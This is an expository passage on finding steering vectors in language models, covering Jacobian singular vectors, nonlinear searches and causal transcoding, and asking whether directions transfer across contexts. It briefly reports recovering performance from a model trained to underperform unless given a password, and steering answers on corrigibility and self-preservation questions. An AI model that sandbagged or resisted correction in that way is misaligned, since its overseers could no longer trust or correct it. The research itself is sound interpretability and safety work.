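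When Mallavarapu and Gu repeated the procedure with nine random seeds, 82.5 per cent of the labels reappeared. They compared only the labels, not the vectors, so the direction labelled "formality" may have differed between runs. Their study is good evidence that a single prompt is enough to find directions people can interpret. But they fitted new directions for every prompt and did not try one prompt's directions on another, so the study provides no evidence on whether directions transfer.

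### The directions to which later layers respond

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, but some of them may hardly affect later layers. In preliminary tests by Mallavarapu and Gu, contrastive vectors (another name for differences in means) steered more strongly than principal components.

For a given prompt, the Jacobian J between a source layer and a later target layer measures how the target responds to small changes at the source. Adding a small vector v to the source activations changes the target activations by about Jv. The vector v of length 1 that makes Jv largest is called the top right singular vector of J. Researchers had already used such vectors to find interpretable directions in image generators.

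If activations have 4,096 entries, J has about 17 million entries for a single token. Fortunately, there is a way to find its top right singular vector without computing the whole matrix. Start with a random v and repeat

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖.

Each round multiplies v's component along each singular vector by the square of the response to that vector, so the component with the strongest response soon dominates. For example, if J is diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then JᵀJ is diag(9, 1). If v starts as (0.6, 0.8), the first round gives (5.4, 0.8), which is (0.99, 0.15) after scaling to length 1. The second round, scaled the same way, gives (1.00, 0.02).

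This procedure is called power iteration, and *Power Steering* (2026) applies it to language models. It finds twelve directions at once by keeping twelve vectors at right angles to each other. Five rounds are usually enough and take about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers, so searching every pair is practical. The procedure cannot determine the sign of a direction, because v and −v produce responses of the same size.

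For one prompt in Qwen3-8B, the top direction at source layer 14 was almost the same whether the target was layer 19 or layer 27 (a cosine of 0.96). But the top directions at different source layers differed, even when they changed the same behaviour.

The direction that power iteration finds can also depend on the prompt. Suppose J is diag(3, 1) at prompt A and diag(1, 3) at prompt B. Power iteration returns (1, 0) at A and (0, 1) at B. Although these directions are at right angles, A's direction still has an effect at B. It moves the target layer by (1, 0) there, compared with (3, 0) at A. To first order, a push three times as long at B would produce the same change as at A.

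A response of the right size isn't enough for transfer either, because the direction can cause a different change at each prompt. If J at B had the rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), A's direction would again have a strength of 1, but it would move the target by (0, 1), at right angles to the change it causes at A. Testing transfer therefore requires applying A's direction at B and checking what changes.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a matrix computed from one prompt to steer a model on other prompts. The matrix is a Jacobian, computed with the network's nonlinear parts frozen at their values for the first prompt. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", its main singular vectors in Qwen 3 8B translate into words such as "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden". For steering, the paper computes the matrix for "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the token vectors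 of a new prompt such as "Here is a painting of the", and adds the result to the new prompt's activations. The model then writes about the Golden Gate Bridge, even where the topic hardly fits. Because the added vector depends on the new prompt, this is not evidence that any fixed direction transfers.

### Searching with larger pushes

A Jacobian describes small pushes, but steering normally uses large ones. In 2024 Andrew Mack and Alex Turner introduced a search that measures the effect of a large push directly. It adds a vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer, often layer 8, and adjusts θ by gradient ascent to maximise

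Σ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖².

Here Zₜ(θ) is the activation of token t at a later layer when θ is added, Zₜ(0) is the activation without it, and the sum runs over the prompt's tokens. To find more vectors, the search restarts from a new random vector and keeps it at right angles to those already found.

When R is very small, the change is close to Jθ, and the search has the same solution as power iteration. With a larger R, they can give different directions. Suppose a push of size s along the first axis changes the later layer by 3s, up to a maximum of 2, and a push of size s along the second axis changes it by s + s². The Jacobian is diag(3, 1), so power iteration picks the first axis. At R = 2, however, the first push changes the later layer by 2 and the second changes it by 6, so the search picks the second axis.

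If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts Mack tried, a range in between gave fluent but different behaviour. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of the model's normal answer, if they changed it at all. Directions with a large effect on later layers are therefore fairly rare, which may be why searching for that effect alone often finds recognisable behaviours.

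### Why a Jacobian can blend two features

Power iteration forces the directions it returns to be at right angles, but the features a model uses may not be. Suppose the later layers respond to two features, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and each affects its own output. J then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Power iteration returns J's right singular vectors, neither of which is v₁ or v₂. The top one is (0.89, 0.45), the sum of the two features scaled to length 1, and the other is (0.45, −0.89), their difference scaled the same way.

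Many different pairs of features produce the same matrix J, so a cleverer analysis of J would not solve this. J determines the features only if one already knows that they are at right angles to each other, that their effects on the later layer are also at right angles, and that their strengths differ.

In December 2024 Mack proposed a method called deep causal transcoding to get round this limit. It approximates the change at the later layer by

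Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αⱼ σ(vⱼ·θ) uⱼ.

Each vⱼ is a direction the network responds to, uⱼ is the resulting change in the later layer, and αⱼ is its strength. The function σ is the same for every j and has three versions. When σ(x) = x, the formula is linear in θ, and fitting it gives the singular vectors of J again.

The quadratic version uses σ(x) = x² and fits the second derivatives of the response. Squaring removes most of the ambiguity. Suppose two features have strengths s₁ and s₂, and the network responds with s₁² in one output direction and s₂² in another. Then s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ can't describe the response equally well, as they could in the linear case, because the square of s₁ + s₂ contains the product 2s₁s₂, which the true response does not. The square of s₁ − s₂ can cancel that product only if both squares have the same weight and output direction, but then s₁² and s₂² would also share an output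 direction, which they do not. The quadratic version can therefore recover features that are not at right angles, provided they aren't too close to parallel.

The exponential version uses σ(x) = eˣ − 1 = x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, which fits derivatives of every order together. Nobody has proved that it recovers the true features, but it needs only ordinary gradients and can learn 512 vectors from one prompt in a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one processor. When it learns a single vector, its objective is essentially the same as that of Mack and Turner's search.

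In safety-related demonstrations, Mack learned vectors from 2 to 16 prompts and tested them on 100 new ones. The exponential version did best, the quadratic version and an approximate linear version came fairly close, and the exact Jacobian did far worse. Using more training prompts made little difference to any version. This suggests that forcing directions to be at right angles hurts transfer more than a shortage of prompts does, although all of these results concern one behaviour.

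### From one arithmetic problem to others

The best tests of transfer use arithmetic, because answers are easy to check. Mack gave a small base model, Qwen-1.8B, problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?", preceded by an example that gave the answer without working. The model also answered without working, and was right only 11 per cent of the time. Mack then learned 32 vectors from one such prompt. Seven made the model work through the problem in steps, and one raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63 per cent.

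The effect differed slightly between prompts. On the training prompt, the steered model first guessed wrong and then reasoned at length to the right answer. On other problems, it often wrote the calculation on a single line.

*Power Steering* repeated this test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using Jacobians instead of the nonlinear search. It computed directions for all 378 pairs of layers and tried them on arithmetic prompts. The best direction, from layers 7 and 25, raised accuracy from about 6 to 90 per cent. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, on further tasks with this direction and another successful one.

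| Task | Vector from layers 7 and 25 | Vector from layers 9 and 18 | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompt | 80.0 | 82.5 | 7.5 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 71.2 | 68.8 | 0.0 |
| Problems with three variables | 85.0 | 90.0 | 6.2 |
| Several operations in a chain | 83.8 | 90.0 | 11.2 |
| Easy word problems | 94.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Hard word problems | 68.0 | 54.0 | 79.0 |

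The vectors carry over well to other problems that assign numbers to variables. The model already got 97.5 per cent of multiplications right when asked directly, so the vectors did not give it new arithmetic ability. They probably make it write out the steps, or help it deal with the unusual format. On easy word problems the model had almost no room to improve, and on hard ones both vectors made it worse.

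Whether this direction counts as global depends on the concept it is meant to represent. It passed every test in the table as a direction for "work through a problem written in this format", but as a direction for "reason carefully about numbers" it fails on hard word problems, where careful reasoning should help most. *Power Steering* suggests that the steering strength caused this failure, since it was fixed at a value tuned for the variable format. A lower strength might do no harm, but nobody has tested this.

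Selection also inflates the headline figure of 90 per cent. The search at each prompt used no labels, but the vector was chosen from the resulting directions for its accuracy on arithmetic prompts. It scored 90 per cent in that comparison and 80 per cent in a later test on similar problems. That is still a very large gain, so selection cannot explain most of the transfer.

Deep causal transcoding gave a smaller gain on harder mathematics. Mack used a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to do badly on a set of mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65 per cent of them with the password and 3 per cent without it. Mack learned vectors from 8 problems and picked the best using another 32. On 100 new problems, this vector raised accuracy without the password to 23 per cent.

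Some vectors transfer between topics as well as between numbers. Using a prompt unrelated to games, Mack found a vector that made Qwen-14B-Chat treat ambiguous questions as questions about Minecraft. When Mack asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model explained how to do it in the game but wrongly recommended fish. The unsteered model answered correctly when the question mentioned Minecraft. So the vector worked on new prompts but also disrupted some of what the model could normally recall. This evidence comes from a few conversations, not a systematic test.

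Mack also trained small changes to a layer's weights, so that the push could vary with the activation. One change, learned on a single arithmetic prompt, made the model reason in Portuguese on every problem, but the model's arithmetic errors differed from problem to problem. Mack's impression was that such changes carry over to other prompts less coherently than fixed vectors do. The extra flexibility should help if a concept needs a different push in each context, but one prompt contains no information about how the push should vary.

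### Is the direction present without steering?

Adding a vector can make a model produce a behaviour in a way it never would on its own. *Power Steering* therefore checked how strongly its arithmetic directions appeared in ordinary activations. It projected the output of the source layer's neurons at the last token onto each direction, then divided the size of each projection by the typical size for random directions. A ratio above 1 means the direction is more prominent than a typical random one.

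For the vector from layers 7 and 25, the ratio was 3.68 on arithmetic like the training prompt, about 2.7 to 3.0 on chained operations and word problems, and 0.60 on word problems without mathematics. This fits a direction specific to arithmetic. The vector from layers 9 and 18 had a ratio of 2.18 on arithmetic but 5.37 on the problems without mathematics, so it seems to reflect something more general about answering questions. The top singular vectors for the same pairs of layers, which did not help with arithmetic, had ratios of 0.34 and 0.20 on problems like the training prompt.

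Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because activations vary far more along some directions than others and any high-variance direction would do better. The drop from 3.68 to 0.60 is better evidence, since it compares the same direction on different prompts. The test also ignores sign, so the ratio would be the same if the model's activations pointed opposite to the steering vector.

Adding more of a direction does not always help, even when the direction is clearly present. The first vector's ratio was 2.70 on hard word problems, nearly as high as on easy ones, yet steering with it cut accuracy by 11 points. The model may already be using the direction there as much as is useful.

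### Comparison with contrastive vectors

If a single prompt contains enough information, a vector found there should work about as well as one computed from many labelled examples. *Power Steering* tested this in Qwen3-14B on corrigibility and self-preservation questions with two answer choices. It compared a contrastive vector computed from 150 prompts with the Jacobian vector and a vector from Mack and Turner's search, each found at a single prompt. Both single-prompt vectors shifted the model's answers more than the contrastive vector did, but at high strengths they often left the model unable to pick an answer, which never happened with the contrastive vector.

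The comparison favoured the single-prompt methods in one respect. Each produced twelve vectors, and the researcher chose among them using their results on the evaluation questions. There was only one contrastive vector, so no such choice was possible.

All the methods worked better on the corrigibility questions than on the self-preservation questions. This gap seems to come from the model or the questions rather than from relying on a single training prompt, which came from the corrigibility set. The contrastive vector had the same gap even though its prompts came from both sets, and so did a variant that summed Jacobians over 32 prompts.

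*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) extended the comparison to seven sets of questions about AI risk. Vectors from the Jacobian method and from Mack and Turner's nonlinear search steered more strongly than contrastive vectors and transferred better from one set of questions to another. The nonlinear search did modestly better than the Jacobian method when the model wrote full answers, but the Jacobian method needed far less compute.

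These good results may not extend to all prompts. Ayyub and Strand found that steering is easiest at a "decision fork", where the model is already close to doing either of two things. *Power Steering* mostly found changes in style and format when the prompts asked for code or stories. A search at one prompt finds directions that the model is sensitive to at that prompt, so it can easily miss a concept that has little influence on the response there.

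### Hundreds of directions for writing code

A direction that works on other prompts may not be the only one that does. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler (2024) started from a vector, found with Mack and Turner's method, that makes the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer ordinary questions in Python. Goldman-Wetzler then trained a second vector that had to be at right angles to the first but produce the same average activation at layer 16. Each later vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

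Most of the first 800 or so vectors, in a space of only 2,048 dimensions, still made the model write code. Some made it write JavaScript instead of Python. Goldman-Wetzler reports that the effect also occurs with different types of prompt, although the published examples all use the same prompt.

Perhaps all these vectors work because each has a small component along one true code direction d. The squared cosines between d and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors could each have a cosine of 0.035 with d. The new vectors are about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, so each could push the activation 0.7 units along d, which might be enough.

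Averaging the vectors gave results that contradict this explanation. If every vector pushes far enough along d, their average does too, and it moves the activation less in other directions, so it should produce code at least as reliably as the individual vectors. But the average of the first two vectors produced code only some of the time, and the averages of the first three and the first 20 produced none.

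These failures make more sense if each vector has its own effect and only works at full length. Vectors stopped producing code when Goldman-Wetzler shortened them from about 20 units to 7, and the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 is only 4.5 units long. If so, the layers between 8 and 16 would turn many different vectors into much the same result.

Goldman-Wetzler considers two possible explanations. The model may store a common feature like code in several places, so that it can use whichever one interferes least with whatever else it is representing. Or the vectors may be artificial inputs that happen to trigger code but are unrelated to how the model normally represents it. Their unusual length favours the second explanation. But the same procedure found far fewer vectors for two rarer behaviours, answering as an alien species and setting a science problem. If it only found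 artificial triggers, there is no obvious reason why the number would depend on the behaviour.

A projection test like the one for arithmetic could help decide between the two. Goldman-Wetzler suggests checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present when the model writes code without steering, but did not run the test. Until someone does, the results show only how adding the vectors changes the model's behaviour. They mean that a successful steering vector is not necessarily *the* direction of a concept, and that two steering vectors at right angles may produce the same behaviour.

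Smaller experiments have given similar results. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors that make a model treat a codename as the thing it stands for, such as "City 12345" for London. The obvious vector to use is the average activation for London minus the activation for the codename, and it works well in early layers. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with this difference. Vectors trained for the same purpose with different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with each other.

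### Vectors with the same effect

Different vectors can have the same first-order effect at a prompt. If J = diag(3, 0), for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same first-order effect because J maps their difference, (0, 5), to zero. The vectors that J maps to zero make up its null space. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove that whenever the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as a given steering vector. They conclude that successful steering cannot establish which direction represents a concept.

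The proof treats the null space of J as the same for every prompt. But if J is diag(3, 0) at prompt A and diag(0, 3) at prompt B, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect at A, while at B the first has no effect and the second has a strong one. Two vectors have the same effect at every prompt only if their difference lies in the null space at every prompt. Testing on varied prompts can therefore distinguish vectors that have the same effect at one prompt.

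Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They took a contrastive vector for each trait and added a random vector at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers then scored the models' texts for the trait. On average, the extra vector changed the scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible.

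The paper's own measurements suggest that the random vectors were not in the null space. When the two vectors had the same length, the random one changed Qwen's scores for the next token by 85 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector did. In Llama the figure was 54 to 84 per cent. So the random vectors did change the models' output, but in ways that the classifiers did not register as a change in the trait. This supports a conclusion that is weaker than the theorem but still useful: a score for a single trait cannot distinguish a steering vector that changes only that trait from one that also changes many other things.

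They also repeated the test on new topics and genres and report no general breakdown. But even on familiar prompts in that test, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but it could also mean that the vectors are not equivalent for those traits.

### Behaviours that do not reduce to one vector

A behaviour can be consistent across prompts even if no single vector produces it. One researcher tested this by training 20 sets of small add-ons for Qwen1.5-14B. Each set had one add-on at each of the model's 48 layers. The training used a few hundred unlabelled prompts, rather than a single prompt. It rewarded each set for making the model's answers different from its normal ones but still confident, without specifying how they should differ.

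For each set, the researcher averaged the difference between activations with and without the add-ons and used the average as a steering vector. Another model then described how the add-ons and the vector had each changed the answers to 96 new prompts. The more similar the two descriptions were, the better the vector captured the behaviour.

By this measure, 5 of the 20 behaviours reduced well to a vector. Three of these vectors could be turned up and down cleanly, one making the model ask more follow-up questions, one making it preach more and one making it show more empathy. The similarity scores ran only from about 0.71 to 0.86, so the boundary between success and failure is not sharp. The new prompts also shared their scenarios with the training prompts, so the test did not cover very different contexts.

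In one of the failures, a set of add-ons made the model rude on almost every prompt, but the average-difference vector computed from that set did not. Although another vector might have worked, the result shows that a behaviour can occur across many prompts even when the obvious direction for it does not produce it.

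## Whether the most effective direction for a concept is the same in every context

A vector found at one prompt can work on other prompts without being the best vector for any of them. If a concept had one global direction, and later layers responded to it in the same way everywhere, searching for the best direction separately in each context should give roughly the same direction every time. Shafran and Geva, in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ran this search for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found very different directions across contexts. How much this counts against global directions depends on how "best" is defined.

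### How a push changes a concept's probability

Shafran and Geva define a concept by a list of tokens. Let r hold a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and let p hold the model's probabilities for the next token. The concept's total probability is then r·p. A small push v at some layer changes it in two steps:

1. The push changes the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, by about Jv. Here J is the Jacobian from that layer to the logits.
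2. The probability of each token y changes by about p_y((Jv)_y − m), where m is the average of Jv weighted by p. A token gains only if its logit rises by more than this average.

Adding up these changes over the tokens on the list gives

Σ p_y r_y (Jv)_y − (Σ p_y r_y)·m = Cov(r, Jv),

the covariance of r and Jv when tokens are drawn with probabilities p. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

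Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the push changes the output overall. Responsiveness is how much room the concept's probability has to change. If the concept's listed tokens have total probability P, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), which is largest at P = 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is nearly impossible or nearly certain. Alignment is how well the logit changes match the concept's list.

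Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "glad", "sad" and "table", and the list for joy contains only "glad".

| Case | Probabilities | Logit changes Jv | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | (2, 1, 0) | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Weak push | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.026 |
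| "Glad" unlikely | (0.01, 0.39, 0.60) | (2, 1, 0) | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| "Table" rises more | (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) | (1, 0, 2) | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

In the starting case the average logit change is 0.7, so the probability of "glad" rises by 0.2 × (2 − 0.7) = 0.26 per unit of push. For a push of 0.1 this predicts a gain of 0.026, and the exact gain is 0.027. When "glad" starts at 1 per cent, the same logit changes have a sixteenth of the effect. All three factors fall in that case because they all depend on p, so they are not fully separate, despite their names. In the last case the push makes "glad" less likely even though it raises the word's logit.

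To test whether real pushes behave this way, Shafran and Geva steered along differences in means in 16,000 passages of web text, counting each factor as high or low when it was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept's probability rose 84 per cent less when capacity was low and 95 per cent less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the probability fell. Since the first-order effect is the product of the three factors, this mostly confirms that the first-order prediction holds for pushes of ordinary size. It also means that steering along a concept's difference in means sometimes makes the concept's own tokens less likely, which a global direction should not do.

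At steering strengths that kept the text fairly fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the model's most probable 2.5 per cent. Shafran and Geva take this as a sign that context limits what steering can promote. That limit is loose, because the top 2.5 per cent of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens is about 3,200 tokens, and those usually hold nearly all the probability before steering. Random directions gave the same pattern, so it probably comes from the way logits turn into probabilities and has little to do with concepts.

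### Measuring a step by its effect on the output

The square of capacity can be written as vᵀGv, with

G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The matrix F turns small logit changes into probability changes. In the starting case above, it turns (2, 1, 0) into (0.26, 0.09, −0.35). G therefore assigns a length to each small step in activation space based on how much the step changes the model's predictions. Two steps of equal ordinary length can have very different lengths under G. Mathematicians call such a rule a pullback metric because it carries a measure of distance at the output back to an earlier space.

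The distance at the output comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a push αv, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½α²vᵀGv. With α = 0.1 in the starting case, this formula gives 0.00305, while the exact divergence is 0.00309. Shafran and Geva tested the formula in real models with 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergences closely tracked the observed ones.

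Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of distance on whole prompts in *Prompt Geometry*. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, changed one token at a time, and measured how much each change altered the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-0.6B. The pulled-back distance between two versions of a message had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the change in probabilities, compared with 0.21 for ordinary distance. They measured distances between the vectors that enter the model, so the result supports the method in general but does not directly test it in the middle layers where people steer.

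In those middle layers, G is much larger in some directions than in others. One way to count the directions that matter is to divide the square of the sum of G's eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. For G = diag(1, 100) this gives 1.02, since nearly all the sensitivity lies along the second axis. In the models Shafran and Geva studied, the median count was between 23 and 47, in spaces of about 4,000 dimensions. The count was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13. Differences in means had 90 per cent more capacity than random directions and 26 per cent more than linear probes, which fits the earlier finding that good probes often steer poorly.

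### The best direction in one context

For one concept in one context, the direction with the highest alignment is

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr,

where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The last part, JᵀFr, is the gradient, along which the concept's probability rises fastest per unit of ordinary length. Multiplying by the inverse of G shifts the direction towards steps that change the rest of the output less. So v* is the direction that gives the largest rise in the concept for a given total change in the model's predictions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, reached the same formula from the other side, by fixing the rise in the concept and minimising the change in the output.

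Shafran and Geva took their concepts from a published list that includes expressions of trust and geographic locations. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 opening phrases, such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept. For each concept, they listed every token that appeared in its training completions but never in the neutral ones. They then computed v* separately at up to 16 token positions in each of eight neutral texts, at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

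In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. In later layers they were more similar, and more so than the best directions for different concepts, but their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models.

Two directions at right angles can still have the same effect, so Shafran and Geva also took the best direction from one context and measured its alignment in another. Its alignment was less than a tenth of that of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40 per cent of it in later layers.

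### What a low cosine means

The cosines alone are weak evidence, because an ordinary cosine weights all directions in activation space equally, whereas the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For example, if G is diag(1, 100) and the gradient is (0.1, 1), the best direction is (1, 0.1), up to length.

| Push | Cosine with the best direction | Alignment, as a share of the best |
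|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | 1.00 | 100% |
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | 71% |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.85 | −55% |

The push (0, 1) is almost at right angles to the best direction but still keeps most of its alignment. The push (1, −0.5) has a cosine of 0.85 with the best direction but makes the concept less likely. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a push raises the concept as much as the best push but differs from it by e, it changes the output by an extra ½eᵀGe. Errors along directions to which the model is insensitive add almost nothing to this change, so Wang and colleagues call cosine similarity to the best direction "the wrong diagnostic".

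Venkatesh and Kurapath report an extreme case in real models. For each of five traits, they compared a contrastive vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores of the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, steering with two vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions produced texts with similar scores. Both vectors may work, or neither may have changed the trait much, since the comparison leaves out unsteered text.

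The borrowing test largely avoids this problem. When λ is negligible, the share of alignment that a borrowed direction keeps equals its cosine with the local best direction, measured with the recipient's G instead of ordinary angles. The last column of the table gives this share, so its figures of under 0.1 and at most 0.4 are much better evidence of context dependence than the ordinary cosines.

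Even so, they may be too low, because the formula can inflate components that the model barely responds to. It divides each component of the gradient by λ plus the sensitivity along that component, so a tiny component can become a large part of v*. That part is harmless in the context it came from but may cause large side effects in another. Shafran and Geva kept λ at 0.0001 throughout. Wang and colleagues argue against a fixed value because the largest and smallest sensitivities in GPT-2 Small differ by a factor of about ten million, and no single λ suits both. They set λ based on the median sensitivity instead. A direction computed that way might transfer better, but neither paper tested this.

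### A useful average of directions that disagree

Suppose the best directions in many contexts all have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each other. With n of them, the squared length of their average is

(1 + (n − 1) × 0.2)/n,

which approaches 0.2 as n grows. The cosine between any one of them and the average equals the length of the average, which approaches √0.2 ≈ 0.45. That is far more agreement than random directions would have. Each direction could be 0.45 times a shared vector plus 0.89 times a vector specific to its context, as in the mixed view. Low agreement between pairs of best directions therefore does not rule out one direction that is fairly good in all of them.

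The average needs many contexts to get that close. An average over only eight would have a cosine of 0.37 with the best direction in a ninth. In the early layers, the pairwise cosines are near zero, so averaging helps much less. With a pairwise cosine of 0.01, even an average over many contexts would have a cosine of only 0.1 with the best direction in a new one.

The same arithmetic applies to borrowed directions. Suppose many of them have equal capacity in some context, each keeps 40 per cent of the alignment there, and any two have a cosine of 0.4 when measured with that context's G. Their average then keeps √0.4, or about 63 per cent, of the alignment. If each keeps 10 per cent and any two have a cosine of 0.1, their average keeps about 32 per cent.

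However, the average cosine can be 0.2 even if only some contexts share a direction. If 45 per cent of contexts have exactly the same best direction, and the others have directions at right angles to it and to each other, the average pairwise cosine is again about 0.2. The average direction is then nearly perfect in 45 per cent of contexts and useless in the rest, so it isn't global. To distinguish this case from one where every context shares a direction, one would need the spread of the cosines and borrowing scores across contexts, but Shafran and Geva's main results are averages.

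### How fixed directions perform

Their steering experiments give more direct evidence that something is shared across contexts. For each concept and layer, they averaged G over the training examples and kept the 128 directions with the highest average sensitivity. They then trained a linear probe, which they called a causal probe, within the span of these directions. This probe is one fixed vector, used in every context.

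The causal probes steered better than ordinary probes, with median improvements of 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama. The steering score combined a judge model's ratings for the concept and for fluency on continuations of 16 neutral phrases. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. So although the most sensitive directions vary between contexts, a common set of 128 directions includes enough of them to be useful. But the causal probes often did about as well as the difference in means, which doesn't require Jacobians, so the improvement mostly corrects a weakness of ordinary probes.

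Some of the variation between contexts also comes from which token the push is applied to. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push along the direction for green has an alignment of 0.88 with the final prediction when applied at the word "green", but 0.14 at the last token. The push at "green" also has a first-order effect 3.2 times as large, although it acts seven tokens earlier. When Shafran and Geva steered only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect, the score was higher than for a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings, by 44 per cent on average. The direction stayed the same throughout, so when a direction seems to work badly, part of the reason may be that it was applied at the wrong token.

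Wang and colleagues compared the side effects of a fixed direction, the difference in means, with those of a local direction recomputed in each context. They tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", in contexts where the model already expected a verb of the right kind. They used each direction to raise the new form to the same probability, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. At the median, the fixed direction changed them 1.4 times as much as the local direction in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. In about 30 per cent of cases, the fixed direction changed the unrelated probabilities less than the local one did.

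These figures overstate how well the fixed direction performs, because they include only cases where both methods reached the target probability. At Llama's layer 8, the difference in means reached it in 56 per cent of cases and the local method in 98 per cent.

Recomputing the direction doesn't explain the whole gain. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that followed the local gradient and ignored G. Its side effects were 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 times those of the full method in the three models, so it was not clearly better than the fixed difference in means. These comparisons cover somewhat different cases, but they suggest that adapting to the context helps mainly when the method also takes side effects into account. A fixed direction chosen to limit side effects might recover some of the gain, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

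### Token lists and neutral sentences

The largest weakness in the evidence for context dependence is that it defines a concept as a list of tokens. Only 243 one-sentence neutral completions determined which tokens to exclude, so a list for trust will contain many ordinary words that happened not to appear in them. Every listed token also counts equally. Even with a perfect list, the best direction would depend on which words fit the sentence. After "I am so", a push towards joy has to favour "glad" over other adjectives, and after "She burst out", it has to favour "laughing" over other verbs. The best directions for these two sentences may differ even if the model represents joy the same way in both.

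A list can also miss effects. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts on prompts unrelated to them. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 36 of the vectors had the intended effect. When the model processed the steered text again without steering, its activations moved along the vector in the direction it had been steered. But the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words with or without steering, so counting only the name would have shown no effect. The vectors may have changed the text in subtler ways, or they may stand for something broader than the concepts they were named after.

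The choice of neutral texts adds to the problem. Shafran and Geva avoided texts that already express the concept because even random directions align with it in those texts. In neutral texts, however, the listed tokens tend to be improbable, so the best direction depends on which of them are slightly plausible. The positions also differ in grammar, since one may require a noun and the next a verb. Eight short texts are few for a claim about contexts in general. A fairer test would compare positions where the same words could naturally come next. The verb contexts of Wang and colleagues are closer to this, but they did not report how much the best direction varied among them.

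Finally, the formula for v* describes a very small push, which may be less of a limit than one would expect. In an artificial model where Wang and colleagues could compute the exact best direction, the direction given by the formula had a cosine of at least 0.997 with it, even at steps far beyond the range where the estimate of the KL divergence is reliable. A more serious limit for steering is that the formula covers only the next token. Shafran and Geva extend the decomposition to later tokens by adding up the effects at each position, but they hold the text fixed, so if a push makes the model choose a different word that leads to a joyful paragraph, the sum leaves out that paragraph.

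## Whether averaging local directions yields global ones

If the best direction for a concept changes from one context to the next, one remedy is to compute it in many contexts and average the results. The differences should largely cancel, leaving what the contexts share. An average can be fairly close even to directions that mostly disagree with each other, but its usefulness depends on which contexts are included and what cancels. Researchers first encountered context-dependent directions in image generators.

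### Averages in image generators

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) computed the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to the deepest layer of the network that removes the noise. Moving an image of a face along the Jacobian's top singular vectors changed attributes such as age, gender or hair length, while moving it along random directions ruined it.

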